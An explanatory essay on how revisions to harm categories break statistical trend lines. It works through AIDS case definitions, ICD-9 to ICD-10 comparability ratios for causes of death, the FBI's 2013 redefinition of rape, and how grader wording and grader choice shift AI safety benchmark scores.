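# Keeping safety metrics comparable over time while harm categories change

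## How a change of categories breaks a trend line

Safety statistics are counts of harms by category: deaths by cause, crimes by offense, a platform's removed posts by the rule they broke, an AI model's answers by the kind of danger they pose. A harm category is a named class of harm that has its own count in a statistic or test, such as homicide, hate speech or self-harm. Most readers want these counts to see a trend, such as whether homicide is rising or whether a new AI model gives dangerous answers less often than the one before it. The comparison holds only if the people counting followed the same rules both times. Over a long period they rarely do, because doctors rename diseases, legislatures redefine offenses, and companies rewrite their content policies.

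A revision is any change to the list of categories, their definitions or the rules for assigning cases to them. A break in series is a point in time after which published figures no longer measure the same thing as before. According to the OECD's handbook on presenting data, any inconsistency of definition causes a break in theory, but statistical offices adjust questionnaires and registers all the time, and many of the adjustments have no appreciable effect. The importance of a revision depends on how far it moves the figures. Breaks reduce comparability, which the glossary of SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics, defines as the extent to which differences between statistics come from differences between the true values.

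### What goes into a count

A reported count is a product of four things:

reported count = events × share inside the definition × share detected × share assigned to the category

The first term is the number of harmful events, in the public's broad sense of harm. The second is the share of those events that meet the definition, and the third is the share of these that the police, a doctor or a testing team finds out about. The last term is the number of cases filed under the category divided by the number of known cases that belong there. It can exceed 1 if people file more cases under the category than belong there.

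The change from one year to the next is the product of the changes in all four terms, so a steady undercount distorts a trend little. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care and 55% of those who seek care enter the statistics. Only about 30% of infections are counted, so 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,400 infections. The count is far too low, but a 10% rise in infections still appears as a 10% rise in reports if the three percentages do not change.

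Crime reporting rates often change. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) examines a 7.1% drop in crime in Charlotte, North Carolina, that the police chief had credited largely to his officers' work. Charlotte's police counted 7,305 residential burglaries in 2010 and 6,352 in 2011, a fall of 13%. Between those years, a national household survey found that the share of burglary victims who told the police fell from 59% to 52%. If Charlotte's victims behaved like the national sample, true burglaries fell by less than 2%. Nobody knows whether they did, because the survey is too small to produce a figure for one city, and even the national percentages have a margin of error of more than three points either way. Brame and colleagues object to ignoring this uncertainty.

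In this example, the detection of burglary changed while its definition stayed the same. A category revision changes the definition or how incidents are filed, and sometimes also affects detection.

### Kinds of revision

An agency can widen a category by adding conditions to it or by moving its boundary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did both on January 1, 1993, when it expanded the definition of AIDS it used for counting cases, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*. The new definition added HIV-infected people with pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia or invasive cervical cancer. It also included everyone with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was below 200 per microliter of blood, even if they had none of the listed illnesses.

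Dropping a category, by contrast, lowers the total. If a platform stops counting spam, its total of rule-breaking posts falls by the number of spam posts, even though users see as much spam as before.

Splitting is common where a catch-all category has grown too large. The old US industry classification put convention bureaus, telemarketing and wig styling together under business services "not elsewhere classified". *The Impact of Classification Revisions on Time Series* (1993), written by the Economic Classification Policy Committee for US statistical agencies planning a new classification, uses this heading to show that when one activity outgrows a catch-all and gets its own category, the catch-all's recorded total falls even if the remaining activities haven't changed. Old figures are easier to adjust after a merger than after a split. If a police force combines burglary and theft, analysts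 can add the two old counts, as long as no case appears in both, but a split requires detail that the old records may not contain.

Some cases fit several categories, and the rule for counting them can change. Under the FBI's Hierarchy Rule, a burglary in which the burglar also committed an aggravated assault was counted only as the assault. Brame and colleagues cite a comparison covering 1,131 US jurisdictions in 1996, where police recorded 105,852 burglaries without the rule and would have reported 105,305 with it, a difference of about half a percent. Such a rule has a larger effect on a category whose cases often also fit a higher-ranked one.

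The last kind of revision changes the grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful, while the written definitions stay the same. AI developers mostly use another AI model as the grader. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had a single AI grader mark them under twelve sets of instructions, which were worded differently but contained the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers were identical each time. Most of the variation came from surface wording. Instructions that called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" tended to produce harsher marks than ones that called it a senior AI safety evaluator.

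The results from Zhang's twelve versions varied far more in some categories than in others. The gap between the strictest and the most lenient was 39.6 percentage points on copyright and zero on harassment. The zero is weak evidence of stability, because the grader found no harmful harassment answers under any wording. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so could not say which wording was right. Changing the grading model raises the same problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven automated graders on one set of Chinese questions and answers. On the questions written to evade safeguards, no grader both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. A new grader may therefore change the mix of errors as well as the score.

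### A worked example

Suppose an agency counts 1,000 events in year one under its old definition. It then adopts a wider definition, under which the year-one count would have been 1,300. In year two, it counts 1,235 events under the new definition.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 1,000 (published) | 1,300 (never published) |
| Year two | not counted | 1,235 (published) |

The published series rises 23.5%, from 1,000 to 1,235. When both periods are counted under the revised categories, the count falls 5%, from 1,300 to 1,235. The revision multiplied the count by 1.3 and the real change multiplied it by 0.95, which together produce the published rise (1.3 × 0.95 = 1.235). A reader who has only the published series cannot separate the two factors.

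The 5% fall is in harm as the new rule defines it. Dividing 1,235 by 1.3 to get 950 shows the same fall under the old rule only if the mix of cases stayed the same. The events counted under the old rule might have risen from 1,000 to 1,040, while the newly included events fell from 300 to 195. The total would then fall by 5%, from 1,300 to 1,235, even though harm under the old definition rose by 4%.

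AIDS figures showed a similar break in 1993, when new criteria widened the definition of a case. Health departments reported 49,016 cases among adults and adolescents in 1992 and 103,500 in 1993, a rise of 111%. Of the 1993 cases, 48,068 met the old criteria, 2% fewer than in 1992. The other 55,432 qualified only under the new criteria, about nine in ten of them on the immune-cell threshold alone. Part of the rise came from a backlog of people diagnosed earlier, which departments cleared over the year. Reports were 178% above the previous year's level in the first quarter and 67% above it in the fourth.

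CDC warned against treating the 2% fall as precise. Once a low cell count was enough to report someone, a clinic had less reason to report the pneumonia or cancer that would have qualified the same patient under the old rule. But follow-up of newly reported patients may have found illnesses that met the old rule and would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The revision changed both who met the definition and how staff looked for cases, so counting the old-rule cases afterward did not fully recover the old series.

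### Responses to a break

Publishers of statistics have several ways to deal with a revision, and they often combine them:

- Mark the break, with a line in the table or a gap in the graph, so that nobody reads a trend across it.
- Double code, which means classifying the same records under both the old and the new rules; the new count divided by the old one is the comparability ratio.
- Draw up a mapping table that lists which new code corresponds to each old code, without reclassifying any actual records.
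- Recalculate history by recomputing past figures under the new rules and republishing them, which the European Commission calls backcasting and plans for many statistics that use its revised classification of industries.
- Publish parallel series, with old-rule and new-rule figures side by side for a period.
- Keep an independent measure that the revision does not touch, such as a household survey that runs alongside police figures or, in AI testing, a set of questions that never changes.

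How an agency can measure the break depends largely on what its old records contain. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, distinguish cases by whether the raw data are consistent under the old and new approaches. If an agency changes only its classification, and its files hold enough detail to apply either version, it can process the same data both ways. If it changes how it collects the data, it has to run both methods at once for a while.

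When Statistics Netherlands switched to a new crime survey in 2005, it rewrote the questionnaire and moved many interviews to the telephone, but had no budget to run the old and new surveys in parallel. The estimated number of offenses jumped while the responsible ministry was campaigning to bring crime down. The agency had to rely on statistical modeling to separate the effect of the redesign from real change. When it redesigned the survey again in 2008, it ran both versions, one with about 19,000 respondents and the other with about 6,500, and kept a smaller parallel sample going until 2012.

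The Economic Classification Policy Committee put the cost of moving one US business register to the 1987 industry classification at $9.8 million over five years, because some 800,000 of its 5.7 million entries needed a special survey and reclassification by hand. Cheaper methods have limits. The OECD cautions that a conversion factor is only really valid for the period in which both series ran, and nobody can say exactly how far back it stops being accurate. Recalculation can also leave an older break in place. US statisticians recomputed death rates for 1980–1998 to fit the disease classification that took effect in 1999, but CDC's *Comparability ratio* notes that they did not measure how this affected the previous break, between the eighth and ninth revisions of that classification.

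### A stable definition or a relevant one

An agency that never revises its definitions preserves the trend, but an old definition may no longer measure the harm people care about. Peter Struijs described this dilemma at a 1991 conference on industrial classification. He said that no one can measure change properly if the measuring instrument changes constantly, but that "not changing it reduces the significance of information on the industrial structure."

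The Economic Classification Policy Committee thought that whether a change justified breaking a time series depended on the category. Splitting a catch-all category loses almost nothing, because its trend never meant much. Redrawing a well-understood category can lose a great deal for a marginal gain, and the committee cited the economist Edward Denison's complaint that US agencies had done this too often. Most cases lie in between. The committee admitted that it had no objective data on the losses or the benefits and would have to rely on judgment. It also noted that a fixed classification does not guarantee a continuous series, since the businesses being classified change what they do.

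The same conflict is sharper in AI testing because the systems under test change so quickly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for meaningfully comparing the success rates of attacks on AI systems. The two scores must measure quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each score must measure its own quantity validly. Scores can meet both conditions even when they rest on a poor definition of harm. Their example is a tester who counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A tester could apply this precise definition unchanged for decades, but it has nothing to do with safety.

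Real tests fail by continuing to measure old concerns. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of AI safety tests and found that 81% covered only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. Two looked for wholly unforeseen behavior. A developer could report steady improvement on most of these tests while a new kind of harm grew that none of them measured.

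One compromise is to keep the broad headings fixed and let the detailed categories beneath them change. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for judging the safety of AI agents, classifies every failure by its source, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Each new setting adds detailed categories under those three dimensions, and *AgentDoG 1.5* argues that results stay comparable at the upper level. The terms probably do stay comparable, but it is less clear that the rates do, because a new detailed category brings in new cases, which change the total under the old heading just as the tuberculosis patients changed the total for AIDS.

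## Causes of death: coding the same certificates twice

Statisticians have measured the effect of revising categories most thoroughly for causes of death. Countries classify deaths under the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of codes for diseases, injuries and external causes that the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains and revises as medical knowledge changes. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and ICD-10 for deaths from 1999 on. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories for causes of death, up from about 5,000 in ICD-9, and some of the rules for choosing a cause also changed.

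Any comparison of 1998 with 1999 therefore mixed real changes in causes of death with the effects of the revision. To separate the two, the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles US death figures, coded the deaths of 1996 again under ICD-10. It had already coded them under ICD-9.

### From certificate to statistic

A death certificate often names several conditions, but the main statistics count each death once, under its underlying cause. The underlying cause is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for an accident or an act of violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. Public health agencies prefer to count deaths this way because preventing the underlying cause also prevents the events that follow from it.

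In Part I of the certificate, the doctor writes the chain of conditions that led to death, with the immediate cause on the top line, the cause of that condition on the next line, and so on down. Part II is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. If the doctor fills in Part I correctly, the coder takes the condition on the lowest line used as the underlying cause. According to Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* (2005), about 80% of certificates mention more than one condition, and some studies estimate that up to a third contain errors, such as a chain in the wrong order. WHO therefore publishes rules for choosing a cause when the lowest line does not give a sensible answer.

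Two of these rules account for much of the break in 1999. Under Rule 3, if the condition a coder has chosen is an obvious consequence of another condition anywhere on the certificate, the coder chooses that other condition instead. Pneumonia counted as a consequence of far more conditions under ICD-10 than under ICD-9. Under Rule A, coders pass over ill-defined conditions when the certificate lists something more specific, and ICD-10 added unspecified cardiac arrest to the ill-defined conditions.

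Suppose a doctor writes pneumonia in Part I and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, in Part II. The death counts as pneumonia under ICD-9, which did not treat pneumonia as a consequence of that disease, but as chronic lung disease under ICD-10.

### Recoding the deaths of 1996

The first results, published in May 2001 in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001), covered 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths of US residents in 1996, or 80%. The center did most of the recoding with software, running the electronic files it had kept from the original coding through new versions of its programs. One program assigned an ICD-10 code to each condition on a certificate, and another applied the selection rules to pick the underlying cause. Staff then matched each new code to the old one by state and certificate number.

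The 80% consisted of every record the center could code in time, so it was not a random sample. The software rejected more than 450,000 records, many because they mentioned rare causes, complications of surgery or other conditions that needed a human coder. Staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejected records by hand before publication. The center also set aside about 40,000 deaths, nearly all from external causes such as suicide and homicide, because the stored files did not contain the final cause. Officials had either still been investigating these deaths when they first filed the certificates or had corrected the cause later.

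Anderson and colleagues argued that the gaps would do little harm as long as the deaths in the file moved between categories in the same proportions as the missing ones, even if the mix of causes was off. They withheld the ratio for any cause with less than half of its deaths in the file, and generally for causes with fewer than 20 deaths. Their argument held up fairly well when the center later completed the file. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, report that all but 21,290 (0.9%) of its 2,318,212 records have codes under both revisions. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia went from 0.698 in the preliminary study to 0.697 in the final one, and the ratio for Alzheimer's disease went from 1.55 to 1.58.

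Before computing any ratio, the center had to make the headings match. It publishes deaths under a list of selected causes, which it had lengthened from 72 to 113 when it adopted ICD-10. The old list put accidents and adverse effects of medical care under one heading, and the new list separated them. A ratio of new-list accidents to old-list accidents would have been too low because only the old count included adverse effects. The center therefore worked out which ICD-9 codes belonged under each of the 113 new headings and used the new list for both counts.

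For septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, the comparability ratio (new count over old) is 21,258 ÷ 17,791 = 1.1949. Under the new rules, the same certificates gave a septicemia death count 19.5% higher than under the old ones.

The center estimated the standard error of each ratio with a standard approximation for the ratio of two totals. Call the ratio C. Each death that stayed in the category contributes 1 − C to the error, each death that left contributes −C, and each death that joined contributes 1. Squaring and adding these contributions gives, for a simple random sample:

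standard error ≈ √[stayed × (1 − C)² + left × C² + joined] ÷ (stayed + left)

*The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Richardson, 2006) includes a table of counts from the completed file that can be used to try out the formula. In that table, 55,687 deaths were counted as pneumonia under both revisions, 26,615 only under ICD-9 and 1,485 only under ICD-10. These counts give a ratio of 0.695 and a standard error of 0.0017, close to the 0.0018 that the center published for its smaller preliminary file.

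The standard error depends heavily on how many deaths changed category. Suicide and septicemia had similar numbers of deaths in the preliminary study, but the standard error was 0.0042 for septicemia and 0.0005 for suicide, because almost no suicides changed category. Ratios for small categories are much less certain. Recoding reduced the number of deaths attributed to syphilis from 33 to 21, a ratio of 0.64 with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.87.

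### Which causes moved

These are the preliminary counts that Anderson and colleagues published for some major causes, with the main reason for each shift:

| Cause | ICD-9 deaths | ICD-10 deaths | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.55 | Looser wording accepted as a diagnosis |
| Kidney disease (nephritis, nephrosis, renal failure) | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.23 | End-stage renal disease moved in |
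| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.19 | Rule 3; septic shock moved in |
| Stroke and related diseases | 129,640 | 137,264 | 1.06 | Rule 3 |
| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.01 | Small flows in both directions |
| Homicide | 12,308 | 12,287 | 1.00 | Almost no movement |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 1.00 | Almost no movement |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.99 | Rule A |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.70 | Rule 3 |

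Rule 3 moved nearly a third of the deaths in the influenza and pneumonia category to the conditions that had led to the pneumonia, including heart disease, stroke, cancer and chronic lung disease. Almost all of these deaths had been coded as pneumonia, as the ratio for influenza alone was 1.01. The same rule added deaths to the septicemia category, because coders now chose septicemia over pneumonia when a certificate listed both. That category also gained septic shock, which ICD-9 had put in a chapter for symptoms and ill-defined conditions.

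Alzheimer's deaths rose mainly because ICD-10 codes more diagnostic terms as Alzheimer's, and the selection rules had little to do with it. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so coders filed terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. About 95% of the added deaths had been coded as presenile dementia under ICD-9.

The count of heart disease deaths fell mainly because, under ICD-10, coders no longer chose cardiac arrest when the certificate listed a more specific condition. The drop was only 1.4%, but the category is so large that this came to 8,841 deaths, more than twice the number that septicemia gained. The total for cancer hardly changed, though deaths moved between types of cancer. ICD-10 classifies a lung tumor as having spread from elsewhere more often than ICD-9 did, so lung cancer had a ratio of 0.98.

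Suicide and homicide were retitled "intentional self-harm" and "assault", but almost none of their deaths moved to other categories. The new coding assigned 30% fewer deaths to pneumonia, even though its title stayed the same. A reader who looked for breaks in the data by comparing the headings in two annual reports would have suspected suicide and homicide and missed pneumonia.

The revision also changed the ranking of causes. Among the same 1996 deaths, Alzheimer's disease rose from outside the top ten to eighth, diabetes overtook influenza and pneumonia for sixth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

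### Applying a ratio

To compare 1998 with 1999, an analyst multiplies the 1998 count for a cause of death by its ratio. The result estimates how many deaths the new rules would have assigned to that cause in 1998. Recorded US deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio for influenza and pneumonia, 0.6982, gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%. The FBI later published a conversion percentage for rape based on the same principle.

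The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*, a guide for people who use the state's figures, gives a smaller example. Wisconsin recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an apparent rise of 19%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the national ratio of 1.1949 gives 379, which turns the rise into a fall of three deaths. The guide prints the ratio as 1.19, which would give 377, so the state must have used the unrounded value.

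The guide then asks whether 376 differs meaningfully from 379. It multiplies the ratio by its standard error, by 1.96 and by the adjusted count:

1.19 × 0.0042 × 1.96 × 379 = 3.7

This gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7. Because 376 falls inside it, the guide concludes that there is a 95% probability that septicemia mortality did not differ substantially between the two years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula applies the ratio twice, because the 379 already includes it. Multiplying the original 317 deaths by 0.0042 and 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 and a range of 376.2 to 381.4. That range just excludes 376, so septicemia mortality did change by the state's own test.

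The test itself is the larger problem, because its range covers only the uncertainty in the national ratio and leaves out the ordinary variation in how many people die of a cause each year. If deaths occur independently, a count of 317 has a standard error of about 18 (the square root of 317), which is much larger than a margin of two or three deaths.

The test that Anderson and colleagues recommend includes both sources of error. For Wisconsin, the standard error is 21.3 for the adjusted 1998 count and 19.4 for the 1999 count, which combine to √(21.3² + 19.4²) = 28.8. The difference of three deaths is about a tenth of that, so there is no sign of a change. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 59 deaths to a rise of about 54, or roughly 15% either way. The adjustment removes the apparent rise, but Wisconsin had too few deaths to show that mortality had stayed the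 same.

National counts are large enough to give a more precise answer. Influenza and pneumonia deaths fell by 458, or 0.7%. The same test gives a standard error of about 370 deaths for that difference, so even this fall could easily be due to chance.

### Other years

The 1996 ratio for Alzheimer's disease was too low for 1998 because the mix of cases had changed. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's under ICD-9 rose by 6%, while those coded as presenile dementia, which ICD-10 moved into Alzheimer's, rose by 32%. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was at least 1.69 for 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

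Wisconsin's table lists 513 Alzheimer's deaths in 1998, which the ratio of 1.55 adjusts to 797, and 1,169 in 1999. A reader who followed the instructions would conclude that Alzheimer's deaths rose 47% in one year. With a ratio of 1.9, the rise would be 20%. Some of that rise may be real, or may come from doctors mentioning Alzheimer's more often, but more than half of the apparent 47% rise could come from a ratio that was out of date after two years.

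So many pneumonia deaths moved to other causes in countries that adopted ICD-10 that WHO narrowed Rule 3 again from 2003, creating another break in the pneumonia series within ICD-10. Software errors also created breaks. In both the American and Canadian studies, the coding program mistakenly put some tuberculosis deaths under the after-effects of tuberculosis. Canada's published figures for 2000 contained the same error, so Statistics Canada considered its ratio accurate for that year but warned against using it for later years, after the error was corrected.

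A national agency's decision can change a ratio, as happened with road deaths. The English text of ICD-10 required a certificate to state that a "motor" vehicle was involved, and under that reading the US ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.85. The French text had no such requirement. The National Center for Health Statistics then decided to treat any vehicle accident on a highway or road as a motor vehicle accident, as it had under ICD-9, and the final ratio in CDC's published table is 0.95. Wisconsin's guide used 0.85, which reduced the state's 753 deaths in 1998 to 642 and made the 761 deaths in 1999 a 19% rise. With the final ratio, the rise is 6%. If the state's 1999 figure followed the center's decision, as seems likely, most of the 19% rise was an adjustment error.

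### Other places and groups

Canada adopted ICD-10 a year after the United States and carried out its own study of deaths in 1999. The study double coded 98,847 records and weighted them to represent the 157,158 deaths outside Quebec. Some ratios were close to the American ones, such as 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease and 1.24 for septicemia, but others differed. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.56 in Canada and 0.70 in the United States, so an analyst who applied the American ratio to Canadian data would have left a large false drop in the series.

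The ratio varied most for accidental falls. It was 0.50 in Canada, 0.56 in England and Wales, 0.77 in the United States and 1.00 in Scotland, according to figures that Statistics Canada collected. When a certificate mentioned a fracture but gave no external cause, ICD-9 classified the death as a fall, whereas ICD-10 classifies it as an accident from an unspecified factor. The size of the shift therefore depends on how often doctors write "hip fracture" without adding that the patient fell. Many deaths left the category in Scotland too, but Rule 3 added enough others to replace them.

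Practice may also differ within a country. Multiplying Wisconsin's 520 deaths from falls in 1998 by the preliminary US ratio of 0.84 gives 437, but the state recorded 595 in 1999. It is more plausible that the national ratio did not suit Wisconsin's certificates than that fatal falls rose by 36% in a year.

The same caution applies to age, sex and race. CDC warns that its ratios may not suit figures for particular groups, because groups die of different combinations of conditions, even though coders in theory apply the rules in the same way to nearly everyone. For septicemia, the ratio was 1.19 for deaths at all ages and 1.38 for infants. The infant ratio is based on only 121 deaths under the old code, but its 95% interval (1.24 to 1.52) is entirely above 1.19.

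Statistics Canada set the strictest limit, telling users to apply its ratios only to Canadian deaths from 1999. It also pointed out that the staff who did the second coding had only recently trained in ICD-10, so the ratios partly reflect their inexperience. The ratios are therefore appropriate for the first year after a switch, when the same people are coding the official figures, but less appropriate once those people have gained experience.

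### The same total, different deaths

A category can have a ratio near 1 even when many deaths move in and out of it. In the completed American file, malnutrition had 3,507 deaths under ICD-9 and 3,535 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.01. But 1,015 of the original deaths (29%) were coded to other causes under ICD-10, and 1,043 deaths from other causes were coded to malnutrition. Firearm suicides had about the same ratio, but only 93 of 17,884 deaths were coded to other causes.

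The swap makes little difference to a national total, but it matters when studying which people die of a cause. Richardson calculated how much it could distort the results of studies that follow groups of workers for decades. These studies compare the risk of dying from a disease between workers who were exposed to a hazard and workers who were not. The result is a relative risk, where 2 means that exposed workers were twice as likely to die of the disease. Exposures were often heavier in the past, so more of the exposed workers may have died while ICD-9 was in use.

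Renal failure is one of the worst cases. ICD-9 coding captured only 72% of the deaths that ICD-10 attributes to renal failure. Suppose a study compares exposed and unexposed workers, the true relative risk is 2, and all the exposed workers died under ICD-9 and all the others under ICD-10. The study would miss 28% of the renal deaths among the exposed workers and none among the others, so the measured relative risk would be 1.44. With the periods reversed, it would be about 2.8. For essential hypertension, the measured relative risk could be anywhere from 18% too low to 22% too high. For lung cancer, the error would be at most 2%.

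These are extreme cases. If the same share of each group died while ICD-9 was in force, the errors almost cancel, and Richardson thought that most studies of cancer could ignore the problem. For causes affected as much as renal failure, he suggested coding every certificate in the study to a single revision. But this requires copies of the certificates and a trained coder. Many researchers now get only the codes, from a national database that uses whichever revision was in force at death.

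### Mapping tables and the hospital change of 2015

A mapping table, which only pairs old codes with new ones, takes much less work than double coding, but it would have missed most of the change in deaths coded as pneumonia. The ICD-9 codes for pneumonia correspond neatly to a block of ICD-10 codes. The count changed because coders had new rules for choosing between pneumonia and the other conditions on the certificate. Statistics Canada lists two things that a conversion table cannot measure, this kind of rule change and a change in what a category means when its name stays much the same.

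American hospital records changed codes much later than death statistics did. On October 1, 2015, hospitals moved from a clinical version of ICD-9 to ICD-10-CM, a more detailed American version of ICD-10 used for both billing and tracking disease. They also adopted a companion system for procedures. Analysts following a disease across that date relied heavily on mapping tables.

Many of the links in those tables are not one-to-one. Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019), in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*, describe an analysis of 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes. The mapping was ambiguous or complex for 36% of the diagnosis codes. Among procedure codes, 55% had convoluted mappings, 40% had simple ones and 5% had no counterpart. An analyst has to decide how to handle each difficult code, so two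 analysts can reasonably produce different series from the same table.

Some series jumped when the codes changed. In data on hospital stays under Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, the recorded frequencies of conditions shifted abruptly in the last quarter of 2015, with changes ranging from −8.9% for irregular heartbeat to +10.9% for psychoses. In a study of a million patients in the veterans' health system, most of the 34 chronic conditions examined were recorded consistently across the change, but Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury became more likely to appear in the records, and HIV and arthritis less likely. A third study, which used the codes to identify older people with serious illness, found no significant difference in their costs, use of care or mortality.

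These jumps are smaller than the shifts in pneumonia and Alzheimer's deaths in 1999, but harder to correct. Kusnoor and colleagues found that researchers had generally not established whether a jump came from the mapping, from coding errors or from the new codes themselves. A jump also includes any real change that happened in the same quarter. Double coding avoids that problem because both counts come from the same records.

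The obvious objection to double coding hospital records is the time it would take. Hospital coders took an average of 43.7 minutes per inpatient record in October 2015 and 37.5 minutes by the following July. At 40 minutes each, double coding as many hospital records as the center did death certificates would take more than a million hours. A sample would take far less time. Statistics Canada designed a sample of 7,073 records, weighted toward rare causes, for the three provinces where it could not use software. A hospital sample of that size would take under 5,000 hours, which is modest for a coding change that affected every hospital in the country.

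### ICD-11

WHO presented the next revision, ICD-11, to its member states in May 2019, for use from 2022. It is fully electronic and has nearly 55,000 codes for injuries, diseases and causes of death, compared with about 14,400 in ICD-10. Kusnoor and colleagues urged health agencies to work out in advance which conditions the change was most likely to disrupt. The table of comparability ratios that CDC updated in September 2026 covers only the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

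The switch to ICD-10 suggests that American ratios for ICD-11 could take a long time. WHO's member states endorsed ICD-10 in 1990, and a team of medical, statistical and computing specialists had to work for more than seven years before the United States could start using it. Canada could not switch until the Americans had adapted the coding software that both countries used. A large double-coding study of ICD-11 will depend on similar software.

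Coding certificates twice for ICD-11 will also depend on old files. The American study lost some records because the center no longer had the original input. Canada had planned to recode every death in the provinces that used the software, but Manitoba had not archived all of its files, and records were available for only about half of Ontario's 81,600 deaths. An agency that expects to adopt ICD-11 can avoid this problem cheaply by keeping what doctors wrote on the certificates, along with the codes.

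## The FBI's new definition of rape

In 2013 the FBI, which compiles national crime figures from police agencies, widened its definition of rape. It had never before redefined one of the major offenses it tracks. Health statisticians could recode the deaths of 1996 because they had kept what doctors wrote on each death certificate, but most police agencies sent the FBI only monthly totals, which can't be reclassified. About a third of agencies, however, sent a record of each incident, and the FBI used those records to count one year's offenses under both definitions.

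### What changed

The old definition, from 1927, was "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will." According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Eric Holder Announces Revisions to the Uniform Crime Report's Definition*, this left out male victims, oral and anal penetration, penetration with an object or a body part other than the penis, rape of women by women, and rape without force.

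The new definition covers any penetration of the vagina or anus by a body part or object, and oral penetration by another person's sex organ, without the victim's consent. Victims and offenders can be of either sex. The definition includes victims who cannot consent because of age, disability, drugs or alcohol, and it does not require the victim to have resisted physically.

Most states already defined rape more broadly than the FBI did. Police in those states still had to report to the FBI only the smaller number of cases that met its definition, according to *An Updated Definition of Rape* by Susan Carbon, then head of the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women. Discussions about updating the definition began in 1999, according to the National Research Council's *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* (2014). The advocacy group Legal Momentum (2012) says women's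 rights organizations campaigned for a new definition for ten years. The FBI's director approved the new definition, which did not change any criminal law, in December 2011, and data collection under it began in January 2013.

Carbon warned that the number of reported rapes would probably go up, and that this would not mean rape had increased. The Justice Department promised to keep collecting figures under the old definition as well until it better understood the statistical differences.

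### Monthly totals and incident records

The older of the FBI's two collection systems, the Summary Reporting System, dates from 1930. Each month an agency fills in a form with the number of offenses in each major category, the number of complaints that proved baseless and the number of cases it cleared. Under the Hierarchy Rule, the agency counts only the most serious offense in an incident. The form does not describe individual offenses.

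The FBI began collecting data through the newer system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), in 1989. Agencies that use it send a separate record for each incident, with up to ten offenses and details such as the time, place, weapon and the victim's age and sex. NIBRS has always had separate codes for rape, sodomy and sexual assault with an object. Analysts can apply the new definition by adding the three codes together, or the old one by counting only offenses coded as rape that had female victims.

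Agencies on the summary system could continue the old series only by counting rapes under both definitions. The FBI added an optional line to the monthly form for the old count, labeled "Historical Rape." *Reporting Rape in 2013* (FBI, 2014) gives the example of a month with six incidents, four of which also met the old definition. The agency enters six as its total and four on the historical line. The four are already included in the six, so adding the two lines would give an incorrect total of ten. Some agencies could not yet report under the new definition because they had not updated their record systems, so they kept sending totals under the old one.

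### One year counted both ways

The FBI's *Rape addendum*, a supplement to its crime report for 2013, gives the result of the recount from incident records:

| Offenses in 2013 incident records | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rape, female victims | 26,994 | 26,994 |
| Rape, male victims | – | 611 |
| Sodomy | – | 7,602 |
| Sexual assault with an object | – | 3,043 |
| Total | 26,994 | 38,250 |

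The new definition added 11,256 offenses, a rise of 41.7%, so the comparability ratio is 1.417. Rapes of men made up only 5% of the added offenses, although public discussion of the change had focused on male victims. Sodomy, an offense code that covers victims of both sexes, made up 68%.

Both columns contain the same 26,994 rapes of women, so dropping the requirement of force added no cases. This fits the FBI's instructions, which told police to count the rape of a drugged victim under the old definition too. But the Justice Department had listed rape without force among the things the old definition excluded. If some police departments had read it that way, the new definition would have raised their counts by more than 41.7%.

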